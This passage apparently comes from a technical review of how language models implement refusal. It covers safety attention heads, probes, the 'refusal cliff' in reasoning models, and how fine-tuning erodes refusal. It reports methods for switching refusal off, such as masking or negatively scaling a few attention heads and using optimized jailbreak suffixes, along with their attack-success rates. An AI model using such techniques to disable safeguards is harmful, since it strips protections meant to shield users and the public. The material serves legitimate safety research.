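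Attention sinks can also distort the totals. A sink is a token, often the first in the text, that receives a large weight from many heads almost regardless of what the text is about, so a region that contains one can have a high total for that reason alone. *Surgery* (2026) reports that sink positions vary between models and that sink strength varies greatly between heads. Subtracting the total for harmless prompts removes the effect of a sink that has the same weight on both kinds of prompt. But if the sink weakens on harmful prompts, the total weight on other tokens must rise, because the weights sum to 1. Reporting the sink's weight separately would reveal this.

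### How averaging hides a change in one head

Researchers also have to decide which heads to include. The table below uses invented numbers to show how much attention weight four heads in one layer place on the instruction before and after safety training.

| Head | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.70 | +0.60 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.40 | −0.20 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.30 | −0.20 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.20 | −0.20 |
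| Average | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |

Head A's attention to the instruction rose from almost none to most of its total, but the average across heads stayed the same. An average can hide such a change even when the other heads don't change. Llama 3 8B has 1,024 heads (32 in each of 32 layers), so a change of 0.60 in one head moves the overall average by only about 0.0006.

In *AISA*, Song, Xie and Yin (2026) trained probes to distinguish harmful from harmless prompts at 15 points in each layer of a Llama 3.1 8B model that other developers had fine-tuned without safety constraints. Head outputs gave the lowest accuracy of the 15 points when averaged over all heads, but the best individual heads did far better.

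Looking only at the heads with the largest changes can make random variation look like an effect of training. Suppose training had no effect on attention, but random variation between prompts gave each head's measured change a standard deviation of 0.02. The largest increase among 1,024 heads would still typically be about 0.065. Researchers can avoid this mistake by choosing heads on one set of prompts and measuring them on another. Song and colleagues, for example, ranked heads on validation data and tested the chosen ones on separate data.

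### Small groups of heads that affect refusal

A more direct approach is to disable heads and see which ones the model needs in order to refuse. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) did this in two ways in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*. To flatten a head's attention, they multiplied its query or key matrix by a number close to zero. This makes all the dot products nearly equal, so the token at position $i$ gives a weight of about $1/i$ to itself and to every earlier token, and the head outputs an average over all those tokens. To shrink a head's output, they multiplied its value matrix by a number close to zero. The head then attends to the same tokens as before but outputs almost nothing.

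They scored each head by how much disabling it changed the model's next-token probabilities on a harmful request $x$:

$$\text{score}(x,h) = \mathrm{KL}\left(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_{\text{without } h}(\cdot \mid x)\right)$$

A high score shows only that the probabilities changed, and the model might be writing nonsense instead of complying. Zhou and colleagues therefore let the model write 128 tokens and counted the answers that an automatic safety check flagged as harmful. Flattening the highest-scoring head for each request raised the share of flagged answers from 0.04 to 0.64 in Llama 2 7B Chat, averaged over three sets of harmful requests. In Vicuna 7B, a chat model that other developers trained from the same base model, the share rose from 0.27 to 0.55.

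The highest-scoring head can differ from request to request, so the researchers also searched for heads that matter across a data set. They ran all the requests through the model, found the main directions in the final hidden states, and measured how far disabling each head rotated those directions. They then built a group by repeatedly adding the head whose disabling caused the most rotation. Flattening three heads in Llama 2 raised the harmfulness rate to 0.72. Larger groups tended to give lower rates because the model began to write nonsense, which did not count as harmful. When the researchers flattened each of the 1,024 heads on its own, most had a negligible effect, and head 26 in layer 2 had the largest.

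Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, ranked heads by the size of their output along the refusal direction at the last token, $|o_h \cdot \hat r|$, where $o_h$ is the head's output and $\hat r$ is the refusal direction. For each of 50 AdvBench requests, they masked the highest-ranked heads and had Llama-Guard-3-8B judge the answers. Masking a moderate number of heads substantially raised the harmfulness rate in Llama and Qwen models. With 50 heads masked, Llama 3 gave detailed answers to requests it had refused before. In Llama 2, the same four heads, two in layer 12 and two in layer 16, ranked near the top for every request.

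Because this score ignores the sign, a head that pushes against refusal with a strength of 3 ranks above one that promotes it with a strength of 2. Some heads suppress refusal, as a later section describes for reasoning models, and masking those would make a model safer. Masking many heads can also confuse the model. With 150 heads masked, 36% of the older Qwen model's answers were vague replies, such as saying it was not sure what the user meant, up from none with 50 masked. Such answers keep the harmfulness rate down, but they are not evidence that any safety mechanism survived.

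Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2025), in *From Concepts to Components*, chose the ten heads whose outputs had the highest cosine similarity to a refusal direction. In Llama 2 7B Chat, most of these heads lie in layers 11 to 18. The researchers then multiplied the heads' outputs by a negative number, chosen by trying several values. The table shows the percentage of harmful HarmBench requests for which the benchmark counted the model's answer as a successful attack.

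| Model | Multiplier | Normal model | Altered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | −1.7 | 0.0 | 71.1 |
| Qwen 7B Chat | −0.7 | 7.0 | 78.0 |
| Gemma 7B Instruct | −0.8 | 8.2 | 84.3 |

A negative multiplier makes the heads push the hidden state away from refusal instead of towards it. The result shows that reversing ten heads is enough to switch refusal off, but not that the model needs those heads to refuse. Setting the multiplier to zero would test whether it does.

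All three groups studied Llama 2 7B Chat, but Zhou and colleagues' most important head is in layer 2, while the other two groups found heads that are mostly much deeper. These findings could both be right, because a head in layer 2 may gather information that later heads use without writing along the refusal direction, and a ranking by output would miss it. Zhou and colleagues also found that flattening and shrinking gave top-ten lists with very little overlap in this model, so whether a head counts as a "safety head" depends on the measure.

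A ranking of attention heads may also depend on the prompts used. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) tested methods that identify individual weights or neurons, rather than attention heads, as important for safety. They ran each method on ten sets of harmful prompts and measured overlap as the number of weights or neurons chosen for all ten sets divided by the number chosen for at least one. The overlap was mostly between 0.28 and 0.72, though one method scored only 0.01 on a Mistral model. It fell further when they excluded weights or neurons that also matter for harmless prompts.

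Their measure is strict, however. If ten lists of ten heads share nine heads and each has one of its own, the overlap is $9/19$, or 0.47, even though any two lists agree on 90% of their heads. Lists that agree closely can therefore have only a moderate overlap, but not one as low as 0.01. Researchers who report safety heads could repeat the ranking on several sets of prompts and list the heads that recur.

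### Attention to the instruction and to the template

Arditi and colleagues examined which tokens the attention heads that promote refusal attend to. In Qwen 1.8B Chat, they picked the eight heads that wrote most strongly along the refusal direction at the last token when the request was harmful. These heads normally attended mainly to the instruction, which contains the harmful content.

The researchers then appended a suffix that an algorithm had optimized to make the model comply. The eight heads shifted their attention from the instruction to the suffix and wrote much less along the refusal direction. Random suffixes of the same length did not have this effect, so the additional tokens alone do not explain the change. The test covered only one model and one optimized suffix.

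Leong and colleagues' results seem to conflict with this, but the two may still be compatible. In six chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families, attention tended to shift from the instruction to the template on harmful requests, and in some heads the shift was very large. But a head that gives the instruction 0.9 of its attention on harmless requests and 0.7 on harmful ones still attends mostly to the instruction. Early heads can also copy information from the instruction to a template token, where later heads read it.

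Researchers used activation patching to test whether the template tokens influence the model's decision to refuse. Patching in values from a harmless request made the model more likely to comply with a harmful one, and the effect was larger at the template tokens than at the instruction tokens. Altering only the template region while the model wrote its answer also made models comply, even though the harmful instruction was still there.

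Leong and colleagues conclude that safety decisions rely too heavily on the template. The design of their patching test partly favors this conclusion, because the model computes the start of its reply at the last template token. Any decision about the reply, such as which language to write in, might depend on the template in the same way. Running the same test on such a decision would show whether the reliance is specific to safety.

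Song and colleagues also found that the last few template tokens matter. On harmful prompts, the predictions of their 16 best heads disagreed while the model read the request, then converged sharply at these tokens. The predictions did not converge in the same way on harmless prompts.

In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) studied the assistant header, the part of the template that marks the start of the model's turn. They took harmful and harmless conversations, stopped the assistant's answer after every 25 tokens, and inserted the header again. They then trained one probe on the hidden state at the inserted header and another on the hidden state at the last token of the partial answer. The header probes classified more than 99.5% of validation examples correctly in every model family, and clearly outperformed the probes on answer tokens. The word "assistant" was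 often the best token to measure, and a plain line break was much less informative than the header tokens.

The harmless and harmful conversations came from different data sets, which could have made them easier for the probes to tell apart. But the probes also worked on other data, where they flagged nearly all the harmful answers and few harmless ones. Their accuracy applies mainly to answers already under way. In the researchers' plots of the hidden states, harmful and harmless conversations still overlapped immediately after the user's prompt and separated more clearly as the answer grew longer.

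The header also affected whether the model refused. When the researchers made Claude Sonnet 4 continue from the first 100 tokens of a harmful answer, it refused less than 25% of the time. Inserting the header again raised refusal above 95%, even after 500 harmful tokens. One explanation is that safety training mostly teaches models to refuse at the start of a turn, and the header makes the model act as though a new turn has begun. A clear signal at the header may therefore reflect a readiness to refuse as well as recognition of harm. This agrees with Zhao and colleagues' finding that hidden states at the end of the template group by whether the model refuses.

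### Whether attention weights explain refusal

Leong and colleagues treat attention weights as a sign of which parts of the prompt influence the model's next token. The main objection is that a head can attend strongly to a token and pass on very little. What token $j$ adds along the refusal direction $\hat r$ through one head is

$$c_j = A_{Tj}\,(v_j W_O)\cdot \hat r$$

where $v_j$ is the token's value vector and $W_O$ is the head's output matrix. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.9 to the first token of the text and 0.1 to "bomb", and the rest of the product is 0.1 for the first token and 6 for "bomb". The contributions are then 0.09 and 0.6. By attention weight, the first token seems nine times as important as "bomb", but "bomb" contributes almost seven times as much to refusal.

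A token's contribution, even a large one, may not come from the word at that position. By the middle layers, the hidden state at a template token already contains information from the instruction, so a head that attends to the template may be retrieving information about the instruction, such as its mention of a bomb.

Zhou and colleagues' comparison of flattening and shrinking is the best evidence for the opposing view. The table shows how much each method raised the harmfulness rate of Llama 2 7B Chat, averaged over groups of one to five attention heads.

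| How they chose the heads | Request set | Flattened attention | Shrunken output |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the whole data set | MaliciousInstruct | +0.68 | +0.02 |
| For the whole data set | JailbreakBench | +0.63 | 0.00 |
| For each request | MaliciousInstruct | +0.46 | +0.22 |
| For each request | JailbreakBench | +0.50 | +0.30 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that these heads contribute to safety by selecting the right tokens, since changing where they attend damages safety far more than muting them. The first two rows also allow a different reading. If the model still refuses when the heads send almost nothing, it does not need their information to refuse. Flattening makes the heads send an unusual mixture of all the tokens, which could disrupt later layers and prevent a refusal they would otherwise have produced. The experiment is therefore good evidence that changing a head's attention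 can change behavior, but weaker evidence that refusal normally depends on where that head attends.

A model can still refuse after a head that normally contributes to refusal is removed, because other heads may compensate. Suppose the model refuses whenever the signal along the refusal direction exceeds 3, and two heads each add 4. Removing either head leaves a signal of 4, so removing one head at a time would make both seem unimportant, even though removing both would end refusal. In *Attention Is Where You Attack*, Srivastava and Panda (2026) found that removing the heads they ranked highest barely changed refusal.

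Compensation has limits, since Huang and colleagues weakened refusal by masking enough heads at once. Results also depend on how a study ranks heads, because those that attend strongly to some part of the prompt may not be the ones that write the refusal signal. A null result for one ranking is therefore weak evidence about another. Arditi and colleagues avoided part of this problem by choosing heads based on what they write, then examining where those heads attend.

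### Attention before and after training

Most of these experiments compare prompts or disable heads in a model that has already been safety-trained. They help explain how that model refuses, but the same attention patterns could have existed before it learned to refuse. To measure what the safety data changed, researchers can compare $\delta_R$ for the same head in a safety-trained copy and a matched control. Both copies must read the same tokens, including the template, or the regions will not match. SafeKey, covered in a later section, also compares attention scores between models with different training.

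Zhou and colleagues replaced the aligned model's attention parameters with those of its base model and left everything else unchanged. The resulting model was nearly as safe as the aligned one. Chat training's changes to the attention parameters were therefore mostly unnecessary for refusal, and changes elsewhere, such as in the MLPs, were enough.

Attention weights may still have changed. A head computes its queries and keys from hidden states, so a change to an early MLP can redirect attention in every later layer even if the attention parameters are identical. Measuring $\delta_R$ in the base, aligned and hybrid models would show whether this happened. Putting the aligned model's attention parameters into the base model would test whether changing those parameters can produce refusal without changes to the MLPs.

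Zhou and colleagues take the result as evidence that pretraining creates most of the attention mechanisms that safety relies on. They also found that Llama 2 7B Chat and Vicuna shared many of their most important heads, although different developers had fine-tuned them from the same base model. Su and colleagues' results for Gemma 2 2B are consistent with this, because the heads most associated with a concept stayed in the same places after chat training. But they tested only "dog", "San Francisco", yelling and the French language. Safety could differ, because chat training changes how a model responds to harmful requests much more than it changes what the model knows about a concept like "dog".

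Song and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3.1 8B that ranged from deliberately unsafe to safety-aligned. Their probes learned similar directions in all of them, so information about harm seems to survive very different kinds of training. The most informative heads were mostly in the middle layers, but in strongly safety-aligned models more of them were in higher layers. This is only weak evidence that safety training reorganizes attention, because the versions differ in more than their safety data and the probes measure the heads' outputs, not which tokens they attend to.

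Huang and colleagues tried to make refusal depend on more attention heads. At each training step, they switched off randomly chosen heads and scaled up the rest to keep the average output size the same. A model that relies on a few heads will often lose them under this method, so training favors spreading refusal across many. Afterwards, masking the top-ranked heads did much less damage, and the models resisted several kinds of jailbreak better. The additional safety training alone could have produced some of that resistance. Training a second copy on the same data with every head switched on would show how much of the gain comes from spreading refusal across more heads.

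## How later training removes refusal while recognition of harm remains

Further training can make a safety-trained model comply with harmful requests again, even when the new data contains nothing harmful. Researchers can study what safety training does by checking what changes inside the model when refusal is lost. If refusal disappears while an internal signal survives, that signal alone is not enough to produce refusal. Using probes, Cao and colleagues found evidence of one such signal: fine-tuned models that refused less still separated harmful from harmless requests at the last token of the request. Newer work looks for the same pattern in reasoning models, whose written reasoning provides many more tokens to measure.

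### Recognition and refusal after reasoning training

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, fine-tuned the 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct on 10,000 worked solutions to problems in mathematics, code and other subjects. They tested the models on 300 harmful requests from the HEx-PHI data set and used GPT-4o-mini to judge the responses. After fine-tuning, the harmfulness rate rose from 10% to 20% in the 3B model and from 13% to 25% in the 7B model.

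Zhu and colleagues trained two kinds of probe on the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, separately for the models before and after fine-tuning. The recognition probe distinguished the 300 harmful requests from 300 harmless Alpaca instructions with an accuracy of 0.98 both before and after fine-tuning. The decision probe used only the harmful requests and predicted whether the model would refuse each one. Before fine-tuning, its predictions in some middle and later layers were more accurate than always guessing the more common outcome. After fine-tuning, this was no longer true in any layer. The researchers conclude that the models still recognize harmful requests but no longer act on that recognition.

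The collapse of the decision probe is weaker evidence than it seems, because some of the fall in accuracy comes from the change in how often the model refuses. Before fine-tuning, the 3B model refused about 274 of the 300 requests, so a probe that always predicted refusal would score about 0.91. The first layer that Zhu and colleagues count as better than guessing scored 0.923 against 0.917, a difference of about two prompts. After fine-tuning, the model refused about 80% of requests, so the same always-refuse probe would score only about 0.80. AUROC would be a better measure because it does not depend on the refusal rate.

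Fine-tuning may also have delayed the models' choice between refusing and complying. Neither model wrote out its reasoning before fine-tuning, but afterwards the 3B model did so in 46% of its responses and the 7B model in 60%. About 40% of the responses with reasoning were harmful, compared with 2% and 4% of those without. If the models now make that choice while reasoning, a probe at the end of the prompt measures too early to predict it.

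In 67% of the harmful responses with reasoning, the reasoning mentioned safety or ethics, which is some evidence of recognition that does not depend on a probe. Accuracy on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge, fell from 69% to 58% in the 3B model, which is some evidence against it. But the test allowed only 16 tokens per answer, so a model that began to reason could have run out of tokens before choosing an option.

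### Locating the layers that changed

To find the layers involved, Zhu and colleagues used centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two models arrange the same prompts relative to one another. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold one layer's hidden states before and after fine-tuning, with one row per prompt and the average row subtracted. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

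where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 1 if fine-tuning only rotated the arrangement or changed its overall scale, so $1-\mathrm{CKA}$ measures how much the arrangement changed. Zhu and colleagues divided this change for harmful prompts by the change for harmless ones. In layer 23 of the 3B model, CKA was 0.819 on harmful prompts and 0.920 on harmless ones, which gives a ratio of about 2.3.

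The ratio peaked in layers 20 to 26 of the 3B model's 36 layers and in layers 15 to 19 of the 7B model's 28. Some early layers of the 3B model had ratios almost as high, but those layers had changed so little that Zhu and colleagues treated their ratios as noise. The harmful and harmless prompts came from different data sets, so a high ratio could reflect a difference in topic or phrasing rather than in harmfulness.

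A second training run on the same reasoning data tested whether these layers matter by penalizing movement of hidden states along a direction that separates refusals from compliant answers. In the 7B model, penalizing layers 15 to 19 kept the harmfulness rate at 11%. In the 3B model, penalizing layers 20 to 26 left it at 19%, and only a wider range, layers 19 to 32, brought it back to 10%. The layers at the CKA peak were therefore sufficient in one of the two models. Even in the 7B model, the penalty also made the model write out its reasoning less often, which could account for much of the gain.

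Zhu and colleagues also report that prompts whose hidden states moved further from refusal became more harmful. But they define positive displacement as a move towards refusal, and in their results displacement correlated positively with the change in harmfulness. That would mean the opposite of their conclusion, unless they subtracted the harmfulness scores in the reverse order.

Training on reasoning data does not always weaken refusal. The same collection did not raise the harmfulness rate in Gemma 3 4B, Ministral 3 3B or the 14B version of Qwen2.5. The 14B model almost never wrote out its reasoning after training, which fits the finding that most of the harm in the smaller models came through reasoning.

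### Why harmless reasoning data weakens refusal

*When Thinking Backfires* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that training on math reasoning raised the harmfulness rate by 5.27 percentage points. Training on a data set that kept the math questions but asked the model only to copy earlier information changed the rate by −0.05 points, which suggests that math text alone doesn't explain the increase. The kind of reasoning also mattered. Training on reasoning edited to take shortcuts, such as confirming a first guess without checking it, raised the rate in all eight models tested. With those shortcuts removed, the rate fell in five of the eight.

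Yan and colleagues suggest that refusal and mathematics compete for the same MLP neurons. They looked for neurons that were more active when a harmful request was reworded to make the model refuse, then set those neurons to zero. The harmfulness rate rose by about 13 points and math accuracy fell by about 18. Disabling the same number of random neurons lowered the harmfulness rate by 2 points and math accuracy by 7. The overlap may be less specific to refusal and math than these results suggest, because neurons chosen for large differences in activity are probably more active than random ones and so more important for many tasks. A fairer control would use equally active neurons with no link to refusal.

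Zhu and colleagues propose a similar conflict between directions. They computed a "reasoning" direction from incorrect to correct solutions and another direction from compliance to refusal, and found that the two are slightly opposed in the middle and later layers (an average cosine of about −0.13 in the layers they first penalized in the 3B model). But the correct solutions were reference answers and the incorrect ones came from the model itself, so the "reasoning" direction could instead represent the difference in style between the reference answers and the model's own writing.

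### A refusal signal that drops as the reasoning ends

*Refusal Falls Off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2025) tracks a refusal signal token by token through the models' reasoning. DeepSeek distilled several of these models from its large reasoning model, R1, by fine-tuning smaller Llama and Qwen models on text R1 generated. The study compares less safe reasoning models with safer ones rather than one model before and after training, so it shows how refusal fails but not which training caused the failure.

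Their probe computes a refusal score between 0 and 1 from a hidden state $h$:

$$P(\text{refusal} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Yin and colleagues trained the probe on 256 examples, using the last layer's hidden state at the last of the tokens that close the reasoning. The refusal examples were AdvBench requests that the model had refused, which they identified by stock phrases in the first 32 tokens of the answer. The other examples were harmless UltraChat prompts with helpful answers. The probe was more than 95% accurate on held-out examples. They then applied it to every token from the start of the prompt to the end of the reasoning.

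In models that did badly on safety tests, the refusal score for harmful requests rose gradually, leveled off at a high value, then dropped abruptly at the closing tokens, a pattern Yin and colleagues call the refusal cliff. Before the drop, the score was about as high as in safer models of the same family, which had little or no drop. The drop was larger in deeper layers. Cutting the reasoning short made the drop smaller and led to more refusals.

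A high score in the middle of the reasoning may mean only that the text is about something harmful. Yin and colleagues interpret it as a sign that the model keeps intending to refuse until the last moment. But every refused prompt in the probe's training data was harmful and every answered prompt was harmless, so the probe could have learned to detect harm, or even just the difference between AdvBench and UltraChat. Yin and colleagues also trained the probe only at the closing tokens, which makes its scores earlier in the reasoning less reliable.

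This explanation accounts less well for the drop in the probe's score at the closing tokens. The request is just as harmful there as at earlier tokens, so a probe that detected only harm should have kept a high score. The probe evidently also responds to something that differs between refusing and complying.

To test for an intention to refuse, researchers can compare harmful requests that the model refuses with harmful requests that it answers. Yan and colleagues did this in Qwen3 4B, which lets users switch reasoning on or off. Harmful and harmless requests were clearly separable in both modes. Refused and answered harmful requests were separable with reasoning off but overlapped within the reasoning when it was on. This suggests that the high plateau in Yin and colleagues' scores reflects recognition of harm more than an intention to refuse. This evidence is not decisive, because Yan and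 colleagues studied a different model and averaged their scores over many reasoning tokens.

### Heads that suppress refusal

The closing tokens are nearly the same in every response, so the information that makes their hidden states differ must come from earlier tokens through attention. Yin and colleagues therefore asked which heads lower the refusal score there. They took each head's output $o_h$ at the closing tokens, passed it through the output matrix $W_O$ with every other head in the layer set to zero, and applied the probe without its final function $\sigma$:

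$$s_h = w \cdot (o_h W_O) + b$$

Because $b$ is the same for every head, it does not affect the ranking. Most heads contributed little, while a small number, mainly in deeper layers, pushed strongly against refusal. Yin and colleagues call these refusal suppression heads. The method measures only what a head adds directly to the final hidden state, so it misses any effect the head has through later layers.

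A few heads could cause the whole drop. Suppose, for illustration, that the rest of the model contributes 3 to $w \cdot h + b$ and two suppressing heads contribute −2 each. The total is −1, which gives a refusal score of 0.27. Removing one head raises the total to 1 and the score to 0.73. Removing both raises the total to 3 and the score to 0.95.

Yin and colleagues then set the outputs of the strongest suppressing heads to zero. Removing 10% of heads this way more than doubled the refusal score, but this was almost guaranteed because they had chosen heads that lowered the score. The effect on behavior is better evidence. Removing 3% of heads, about 31 in a model with 1,024, brought the rate of harmful answers below 10%, as classified by Llama Guard 4. They tested plain requests from JailbreakBench and disguised ones from WildJailbreak.

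They do not report removing the same number of random heads, so general damage could explain some of the improvement. They limited the ablation to 3% when generating text because removing many heads can turn the output into nonsense, which a judge would count as harmless. A test on harmless requests would show whether the altered model had begun to refuse everything. Their formula scales a head's output at every token, so the ablation may have changed the reasoning as well as the final step. Removing the heads only at the closing tokens, with the reasoning held fixed, would test whether suppression happens there.

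Yan and colleagues found heads with the opposite role in Qwen3 4B. With reasoning off, the template contains an empty reasoning span, and some heads attend strongly to it when the model produces the first token of its answer. In layer 10, for example, one head attended mainly to the word "assistant" with reasoning on and to the empty span with reasoning off. Removing such heads lowered the refusal signal at the span more than removing random heads did. The random heads are a useful control, but the experiment measured a probe score rather than the model's answers. The shift in attention is partly unavoidable, because the empty span does not exist when reasoning is on. Comparing refused and answered requests with reasoning off would show whether attention to the span correlates with refusal.

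The suppressing heads are a different group from the safety heads in chat models, since removing a suppressing head makes a model safer.

### Repairing refusal with 700 examples

If a model already recognizes harmful requests, it might need only a little training to refuse them again. Yin and colleagues tested this by training on examples where the refusal score fell most from its peak during the reasoning to the end of the reasoning. They chose these from 40,000 WildJailbreak examples and compared their selection with three alternatives on two distilled models. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers.

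| Examples chosen | Number | JailbreakBench, Llama 8B | JailbreakBench, Qwen 7B | WildJailbreak, Llama 8B | WildJailbreak, Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0 | 32.0 | 31.2 | 19.0 | 38.0 |
| All | 40,000 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| By keywords | 21,566 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 5.2 | 2.4 |
| By Llama Guard | 5,616 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 6.5 | 1.8 |
| By largest drop | 700 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

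The paper gives the share of data needed as 1.7% in its abstract and 1.3% in its introduction. The first figure refers to the 700 examples in the results table, which are 1.75% of 40,000. The second would be about 520 examples, but the table has no row for a set of that size. According to the introduction, this smaller set brought the rate of harmful answers below 5%, whereas with the 700 examples the rate was between 3% and 6%.

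The 700 examples did nearly as well as the full set and preserved slightly more of the models' accuracy on general knowledge and science questions. But the table doesn't compare them with 700 random examples. Bianchi and colleagues made models much safer with a few hundred safety examples that they had not selected by any internal signal, so a random set might have worked almost as well. The result supports the idea that refusal is easy to restore, but it doesn't show that the drop in the refusal score is the best way to choose the data.

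### Where in the reasoning a model settles on refusing

A drop at the end of the reasoning does not necessarily mean that the model decides there. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2026) looked for the point of decision by generating many responses to the same request. The researchers gave four reasoning models 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts, generating five reasoning traces for each prompt and five answers from each trace. StrongREJECT's judge scored each answer's compliance from 0 to 1.

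Answers that shared the same reasoning varied much less than answers that did not, whereas the two groups should vary about equally if the reasoning had no influence. The standard deviation would drop somewhat by chance, since it tends to be smaller for five answers than for 25. If the answers were coin flips, it would fall from about 0.49 to 0.43. But each model had prompts for which it fell from about 0.5 to almost zero, so the reasoning largely determined the outcome for those prompts.

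Yamaguchi and colleagues then cut the reasoning off after each sentence and had the model write the rest ten times from each point. They selected 32 prompts per model on which the outcome depended strongly on the reasoning, so the prompts are not typical. In the distilled Llama 8B model, the first sentence often determined the outcome. In GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model trained to reason about safety policies, the outcome became fixed more gradually. The two models differ in size as well as training, so the cause of this difference is uncertain.

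Small differences in the first sentence could determine whether the model complied. For a request about identity theft, opening with the model "trying to figure out" how someone might do it led to an average compliance score of 0.98 over 15 responses. The score fell to 0.00 when the opening was that "someone is asking me" how to do it. In the distilled Qwen 7B model, the same two sentences gave scores of 1.00 and 0.13. Both models learned from R1's text and may have picked up the same associations from it.

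In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) place the failure even earlier. They compared three distilled models with ordinary chat models from the same families, using refusal vectors derived from the chat models. While the models read a harmful prompt, the refusal signals in the two groups were partly similar. At the first generated token, the signal stayed high in the chat models but dropped sharply in the distilled ones.

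Forcing the reasoning to begin with the word "Safety" cut harmful answers on StrongREJECT from 37% to 4% in the distilled Llama 8B model and from 49% to 20% in the Qwen 7B model. Adding the refusal vectors at the first token had a similar effect. These results show that the start of the reasoning influences the outcome, but the word "Safety" also gives the reasoning a topic and may make the model more cautious in general. A longer opening about thinking of safety first raised over-refusal on XSTest from 5% to 22% in the Llama model and from 13% to 38% in the Qwen model.

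The drop in the signal is less likely to be the cause. Distilled models usually begin their reasoning with "Okay" or "Alright", while a refusing chat model begins with "I'm sorry". Yang and colleagues found that the final layers favored "Okay" and suppressed refusal words even in responses that eventually refused. The Llama model's signal also dropped on harmless prompts. The signal may therefore drop because reasoning does not open with an apology.

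When the first sentence has already settled the outcome, the refusal cliff at the closing tokens cannot be where it is determined. The suppressing heads may instead pass information about the decision from the reasoning to the start of the answer, which would explain why removing them changes behavior even when the decision came much earlier.

Refusal in reasoning models also seems to depend less on a single direction. Yamaguchi and colleagues computed refusal directions from the end of the prompt and from the reasoning tokens. Ablating these directions increased compliance in all four models, but less reliably than Arditi and colleagues' method did in chat models. The ablation also typically reduced scores on reasoning tests by 5% to 30% of their original value.

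### Guard models can lose the separation itself

Recognition of harm does not always survive later training. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three guard models (models trained to classify content as harmful or harmless) on 2,000 harmless Alpaca examples. They measured how well the final layer's hidden states separated harmful from harmless content using a Fisher score, which divides the distance between the two groups' averages by the spread within the groups. They measured the refusal rate by keyword matching on 20 harmful prompts.

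| Guard model | Refusals before (%) | Refusals after (%) | Fisher score before | Fisher score after | Distance before | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 2B | 85 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.00 | 12.19 | 0.00 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 5 | 15 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 12.34 | 9.97 |
| WildGuard | 35 | 5 | 0.97 | 1.01 | 11.03 | 7.94 |

Hossain and colleagues argue that guard models concentrate their safety information in a few directions, which makes it easy for fine-tuning to destroy. Granite Guardian is their main example, but its results look more like those of a broken model than of one that has only lost the distinction between safe and harmful text. The distance between the averages, the Fisher score, the CKA and the cosine similarity to the original states all fell to exactly 0.00. All-zero hidden states would produce this pattern. None of the 20 outputs was a refusal or a harmful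 answer. Testing whether the model could still respond to ordinary text would help show whether it was broken.

Llama Guard 3 provides better evidence that separation can weaken, since its Fisher score fell by about a quarter. Its refusal rate rose, but this means little because the model normally outputs a label instead of declining a request. The keyword test classified 90% of its original outputs as neither refusals nor harmful answers.

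WildGuard behaves more like the chat models. Its refusals fell from 7 of 20 prompts to 1, while its Fisher score stayed almost the same. In a larger test on four sets of harmful requests, its rate of harmful answers rose from 9.2% to 17.1%. Guard models therefore vary, and one can become less safe without losing the separation.

### What a successful probe can show

Zhu and colleagues' recognition probe can still tell their harmful prompts from their harmless ones after the model is fine-tuned. This does not establish that the model "knows" a request is harmful and ignores this, because the probe may have learned a property other than harm. The two prompt sets, HEx-PHI and Alpaca, differ in topic and wording, and Lee and colleagues found that word counts alone almost perfectly separated Alpaca from another set of harmful requests. A probe could therefore reach an accuracy of 0.98 on any model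 that still represents the subject of a prompt. A much stronger test would use pairs of requests that share their wording and differ only in harm.

A new probe trained after fine-tuning can also find information that the model no longer uses. Suppose harmful requests start at $(1, 0)$ and harmless ones at $(-1, 0)$, and later layers trigger a refusal whenever the first number is positive. Fine-tuning then moves the harmful requests to $(-1, 1)$ and the harmless ones to $(-1, -1)$. A new probe can separate them perfectly by the second number, but the model refuses neither, because refusal still depends on the first number, which is now negative for both.

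Zhu and colleagues trained new probes after fine-tuning, so their result is compatible with such a change. Cao and colleagues reused their original probes, so the separation that remained at the last token of the request was still along the original direction. The models with weakened refusals had lost most of this separation at the end of the template, but a new probe might still have scored highly there.

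Even if a probe detects harm along the original direction, an intervention is needed to show that the model uses the signal. In ordinary chat models, Zhao and colleagues found that adding the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer about whether a request could cause harm. Repeating this test on a model that no longer refuses would separate two possibilities. If adding the direction still changes the model's answer about harm but no longer causes refusals, the link between recognition and refusal has weakened. If it changes neither, the model no longer uses the information the probe detects to judge harm or to refuse.

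A probe's failure also doesn't prove that the model lacks the information. Before fine-tuning, Zhu and colleagues' 3B model answered only about 26 of the harmful requests, which is very little data for learning a decision boundary in 2,048 dimensions. A model may also encode the information in a form that a linear probe cannot detect, and a reasoning model may not yet have made its decision at the token researchers probe.

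## SafeKey, a method that trains attention and hidden states directly

A probe can find a safety signal that the model doesn't use. One way to learn more is to strengthen the signal during training and see whether the model's behavior improves. *SafeKey* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) did this with reasoning models. (These are not the Zhou and colleagues who disabled attention heads.) It added one training objective that makes hidden states easier to classify as safe or unsafe, and another that makes the model rely more on its own restatement of the user's request.

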